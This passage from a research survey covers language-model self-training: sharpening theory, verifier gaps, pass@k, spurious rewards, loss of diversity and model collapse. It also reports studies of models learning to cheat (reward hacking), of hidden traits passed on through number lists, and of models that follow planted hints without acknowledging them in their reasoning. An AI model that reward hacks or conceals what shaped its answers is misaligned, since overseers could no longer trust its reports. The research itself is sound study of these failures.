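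Discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* on LessWrong revealed two limits in the evidence. The training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers had not trained a model on the programs without the rationales, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. The researchers found the same result in a multiple-choice version of the task, but they don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

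### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Checking the rationales as well might not remove every trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. A teacher model's prompt says that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
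2. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student, which starts as the same model without that prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it often chooses cats.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. The effect also depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and most of it disappears when researchers exclude these positions from training. The teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector when fine-tuned on the numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), code and reasoning traces can also pass on traits.

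Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The matrices B and A are narrow, the rank r sets how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 22.0% after training at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. Subliminal learning also mostly depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When the test had no system prompt, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

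Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results. Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and in self-training they always do. The risk is greatest when the model that writes the data has something the student lacks, such as a different prompt or earlier training as a specialist. In the cheating experiment, subliminal learning may have added to the effect on GPT-4o-mini, but it can't explain the whole effect, because the data also affected other base models.

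### How often models mention a hint

Testing whether a rationale is faithful requires some independent knowledge of what influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the ideal as the prompt influencing the answer only through the rationale. In that case, changing the prompt while keeping the rationale fixed should not change the answer. In an unfaithful model, the prompt also influences the answer directly.

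Most tests create such a shortcut on purpose by adding a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, researchers take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change. The score is

faithfulness = (switches where the rationale acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

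If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, it scores 25%. Open-ended questions work better than multiple-choice ones because a model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the average rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with DeepSeek-R1 at 66.6%. These averages weight each type of hint equally, and weighting each switched answer equally raises the highest rate to 89.9%. Models acknowledged pressure to be consistent only 34.2% of the time, but more explicit hints over 70% of the time.

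*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed models on medical questions. Wrong hints changed 72% to 82% of the models' answers to the hinted answer. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Acknowledgment rates for closed models may be too low, because companies often show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

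A hint test covers only one kind of influence, and models may be more faithful on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarizes evidence that rationales tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Even when the model needs the reasoning, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens store the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and that reading them as English can mislead readers about what they do.

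Keeping only rationales that lead to correct answers is unlikely to filter out unfaithful ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between how unfaithful a rationale is and whether its answer is right. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, so a model's confidence may be a better sign of faithfulness than its accuracy. Rewarding the wording of a rationale can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic (2025) states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it refrains from training on the model's chain of thought.

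## Whether self-training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Self-training often makes a model's single answers more accurate, and this can happen in two ways. The model may learn to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may more reliably produce solutions that it used to find only occasionally. The difference affects how much repeated self-training can improve the model. If training only makes existing ability reliable, progress should stop once the model always gives the best answer it could already produce.

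### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that trained PaLM on majority answers, formalized the view that self-training makes existing ability reliable. A model that trains on its own text without outside feedback receives no new information, so it is puzzling that it improves at all. They suggest that a model can contain knowledge that sampling rarely brings out. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard.

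For example, suppose a response has two parts, and the first is A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%. After A, there are two equally likely second parts, so each of those responses has a probability of 30%. After B, one second part has a probability of 90%, so that response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding misses this most likely response because it starts with A, the more likely first part.

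Sharpening means moving a model's probability towards the responses that score highest on a reward that the model computes itself. This reward can be the model's own verdict or an answer's share of the votes. In the theorems of Huang and colleagues, it is the log-probability of the response under the original model. Let y*(x) be the original model's most likely response to prompt x. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

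Pₓ[ π̂(y*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give the original model's top-ranked response at least 90% of the time, on at least 95% of prompts. Once that response has a probability above one-half, greedy decoding will always produce it. The definition does not require the response to be correct, so if the top-ranked response to a question is wrong, a perfectly sharpened model always gets that question wrong.

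The cost of sharpening depends on how often the original model already gives its favorite response. The relevant measure is the coverage coefficient,

C = E[ 1 / π(y*(x)|x) ],

which is 100 if the favorite response has a probability of 1% on every prompt. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C in the worst case, for any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on C for some classes of model. But the target is still the original model's favorite response, so exploration only makes it cheaper to find.

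In one set of experiments, taking the most likely of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding before training, fine-tuning a small Phi-3.5 model on responses chosen this way made it 19% more accurate on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. The method sometimes picked responses that were likely because they were short and left out the reasoning.

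*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) offers some of the best evidence that sharpening explains much of what reinforcement learning does. Its method leaves the base model π unchanged and samples from a power distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to π(y|x)^α. With α above 1, this favors whole responses that were already likely. The method nearly matched GRPO on the kind of task GRPO had trained on, and sometimes outperformed it on others. The result fits the theory well, because rewarding responses for their log-probability under the base model, with a KL penalty of strength β, also leads to a power distribution, with α = 1 + 1/β.

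### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if they separate good responses from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this separation directly. If J(f) is the accuracy of model f, and f_w is the distribution of its responses after weighting them by its own verdicts, then

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%, are right. The gap between this and the model's original accuracy is 17 points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. The relative gap is the gap divided by the 60 points left for improvement, or about 29%. If fine-tuning reproduces the accuracy of the accepted answers to within some error, the model gains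 at least the gap minus that error.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from base models in several families. The smallest models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had no positive gap on mathematics with almost any checking method. When the check included reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size, presumably because recognizing a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid instantly, but only models with about 70 billion parameters gained anything from checking their own 4-by-4 grids, which suggests that a task being easy to check in principle helps only if the model can check it. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the grids and had a gap of 17.0 points.

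The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the accuracy gained in the first round came from learning the required answer format. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, and the researchers attribute the drop to the models' failure to recognize rare correct answers.

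### Base models given many attempts

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. After training, the model solves one problem every time and the other never, so its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k only when k is 35 or more.

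In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with an answer key. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

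On AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The base model also gave the trained model's rationales about the same probability per token as its own more typical responses, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the model find correct solutions more efficiently but adds no new ways of reasoning. With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every k.

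A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model failed under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts, and it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so it could already solve these problems before the training, though not reliably.

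The improvement still matters. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but someone who needs an answer gains little from a model that is right once in 256 attempts unless something can pick out the correct one.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can give the base model too much credit by counting lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the rationale are correct. When a small DeepSeek model judged the rationales, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

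Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, and read some of the rationales. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound rationale. On AIME, five of six clear cases did. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports, from a manual check, that most correct answers came from valid reasoning, especially at large k. The base models overtook the trained ones in programming too, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

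Lucky guesses thus explain some of the base models' lead on mathematics, but probably not the whole pattern. The hand checks covered few problems, and the automatic judge could favor one model by rejecting valid but messy solutions from the other.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone improves the reasoning. Let p be the share of sound rationales, and let α and β be the chances of a right answer after sound and flawed ones. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

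(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound rationales and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these are +1.46 and −0.36. Sound rationales become more common whenever α exceeds β. But this is compatible with sharpening, because the theorem concerns how often the model writes sound rationales and not whether they are new. If p is zero, there are none to reward.

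### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL (2025), improved a model on tasks where its base model did poorly, such as puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Wen and colleagues say the ProRL researchers suspected that other experiments had covered a single subject and ended before the model had explored much. The ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

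*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a modest gain of the same kind. Most of the early improvement in its main experiment came from formatting. Accuracy then appeared to level off, but over 2,000 more training steps, accuracy measured regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Problems that the base model never solves are a more direct test. Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colors on a tape. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen either during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given color sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

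Ordinary GRPO also failed, since every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues then trained in two phases:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. After about 100 steps, this stopped helping, and fully correct programs were still extremely rare.
2. The reward switched to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

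The trained model solved the whole test set, so reinforcement learning can do more than make frequent successes reliable. But this result required partial credit, which gave the model outside information about which failed programs were closer to working. Most mathematics problems don't provide such information. In a separate test on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and problems that combined skills, but mostly failed when a problem required a different approach.

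The base model could still have a true success rate of about one in 4,000 even though it failed all 12,800 attempts. A model gives any text at least a tiny probability, so saying that training adds ability makes sense only for a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues make the same point about astronomically large numbers of attempts.

On long problems, making existing steps reliable can have the same practical effect as adding ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems makes the model 95% reliable at each step, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before this training, but it would almost never have completed the proof. Models trained with STaR progress from short sums to long ones in much the same way.

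### Rewards unrelated to correctness

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, even a poor reward might be enough to improve accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with each of several rewards. The table shows the gains in MATH500 accuracy, in percentage points.

| What earns the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
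| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested test-time reinforcement learning on majority votes, which often failed outside the Qwen family. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards worked clearly better even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

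Training amplified habits such as "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python as part of its rationale without running it. Before training, Qwen did this in 65% of its responses. It was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest, or 49% overall. If training had only raised the share of code reasoning to 90%, accuracy would have risen to about 58%. The actual gain from training with coin-toss rewards was more than twice that increase, so something else must have changed too.

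The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of coin-toss rewards to GRPO's clipping. These rewards are unrelated to what the model writes, so they should otherwise have no average effect. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random updates can therefore strengthen common habits more freely than rare ones.

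*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two competing explanations for why spurious rewards improve scores. One is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. The other is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit for other reasons.

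Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve it. They argue that such rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when an OLMo model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included instructions for solving mathematics problems.

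The cause is still unsettled, but a gain on an old benchmark with a Qwen model does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. This weakens some of the evidence for learning from majority votes, much of which comes from Qwen2.5 models and MATH500.

### Loss of diversity

Training can narrow the range of solutions a model produces even when every reward is correct. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty need not do this, because its ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two correct solutions earn the same reward, so if one was four times as common as the other, it stays four times as common. Actual training falls short of this ideal because it uses a limited number of samples, and a solution that is never sampled is not reinforced. Yue and colleagues tried to restore the variety by raising a trained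 model's sampling temperature, but it still solved fewer problems than its base model when both were given many attempts.

Self-distillation narrows a model even in theory. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the version in which the teacher's prompt contains a correct solution d, as in SDPO. They proved that its ideal result, again with a KL penalty of strength β, is

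π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( E_d[ log (π₀(y|x,d) / π₀(y|x)) ] / (1 + β) ).

Here π₀ is the original model, and the exponent measures how much more likely the teacher is to produce solution y when its prompt includes other correct solutions. Common solutions have an advantage because the solution in the prompt is usually common too.

Suppose a model produces one correct solution 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. The teacher is given the first in 80% of cases and the second in 20%. Being given a solution doubles the probability the teacher assigns to it and halves the probability it assigns to the other. With β close to zero, training raises the ratio of the first solution's probability to the second's from 4 to 4 × 2^1.2, or about 9. If the improved model then becomes the teacher, the ratio grows again.

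Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen3 model to find paths through graphs. Each training graph had several routes to the goal, some with 11 nodes and others with 15. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, but further attempts seldom solved anything new. It failed completely on graphs where some routes were missing an edge, because models could solve these only if they had learned varied routes. GRPO did better but also used a fairly narrow range of routes. An extra reward for attempts that differed from the rest of their group widened the range considerably. On science questions, self-distillation again had the better pass@1 and the flatter pass@k curve, which may be a hidden drawback of SDPO's good results in chemistry and other narrow subjects.

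### Model collapse

Model collapse is a broader decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. Rare kinds of text disappear and errors build up. Sampling alone can make rare text disappear. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method and the model trains on 100 random solutions each round, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method in any given round. A model that copies those samples exactly will never use the method again.

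If each round of training copies n random samples from the previous round, the chance that two solutions use different methods shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After 100 rounds, that chance is 37% of its original value with 100 samples per round, and 99% with 10,000. Real models generalize from their samples instead of copying them, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

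Song and colleagues cite evidence that filtering with a reliable verifier can prevent collapse, because it keeps mistakes out of the next round's training data. But checking answers doesn't prevent the loss of rare correct methods, and it can't bring back a method that has vanished. Fresh data can, whether it comes from people, new problems or a different model. Restarting each round from the original pretrained model, as STaR does, may also help, since the rare method is still in those weights. Models trained on their own votes collapse for a different reason, which is that the model learns to satisfy a faulty reward, so more samples wouldn't prevent it.

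Mohri and colleagues proposed making a model consistent across rewordings of a question, which is an alternative to sharpening. They proved that any method with a guarantee of improvement like theirs must in effect enforce some form of consistency, and they extended their guarantees to cases where the ideal model is not perfectly consistent.

### Self-training compared with an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model loses by judging its own work. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For instance, A says that B is a knave, and B says that both are knights. If B were a knight, both would be knights, but A's statement would be false. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. Adding people makes the puzzles harder, and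 every puzzle has exactly one solution.

The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers made pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) from the solutions with clear verdicts. For comparison, they used the true answers instead of the verdicts. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
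|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round, true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round of each, own verdicts first | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

Three rounds of training in which the model judged its own answers helped less than one round with the answer key. After one round, training with the key scored more than 7 points higher on puzzles with up to five people, but only about 4 points higher on larger ones, which the model seldom solved either way. Moving from easy puzzles to hard ones raised the best result without a key to 44.8%, while the best result with one was 53.3%.

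Model size mattered a great deal. A model with 1 billion parameters barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. One with 12 billion reached 52.8% by revising its solutions after its own feedback, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached with true answers. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gain relatively more from their own checks. But 53.6% is hardly more than the smaller model achieved with true answers, so the training method may have limited the larger model in both cases.

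Qi and colleagues also tried self-training on a general set of reasoning problems. Gains on other benchmarks were modest, and some scores fell. The researchers deliberately excluded tools, other models and outside feedback, so their results provide little evidence about self-training loops that can run code or check proofs.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the solutions weren't in the training data. Models can therefore do more than repeat solutions they have read, which rules out the crudest version of the argument against self-training.

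The new proofs don't settle the dispute over pass@k. The base models behind these systems may have given the proofs a very small probability, and training may have raised it by making each step more reliable, as in the example of the 20-step proof. Sharpening in that sense could produce new mathematics. To find out whether it did, someone would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. The developers have not disclosed enough about how they trained these systems for outsiders to make the comparison.

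Heavy search makes it even harder to attribute a system's success to training. If a system has a one in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem in a single attempt, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, which a proof checker can identify, all without any change to the model's weights. That externally checked proof does become new training data for the next model. The search and the checker then supply what self-judgment lacked in the experiments of Qi and colleagues.
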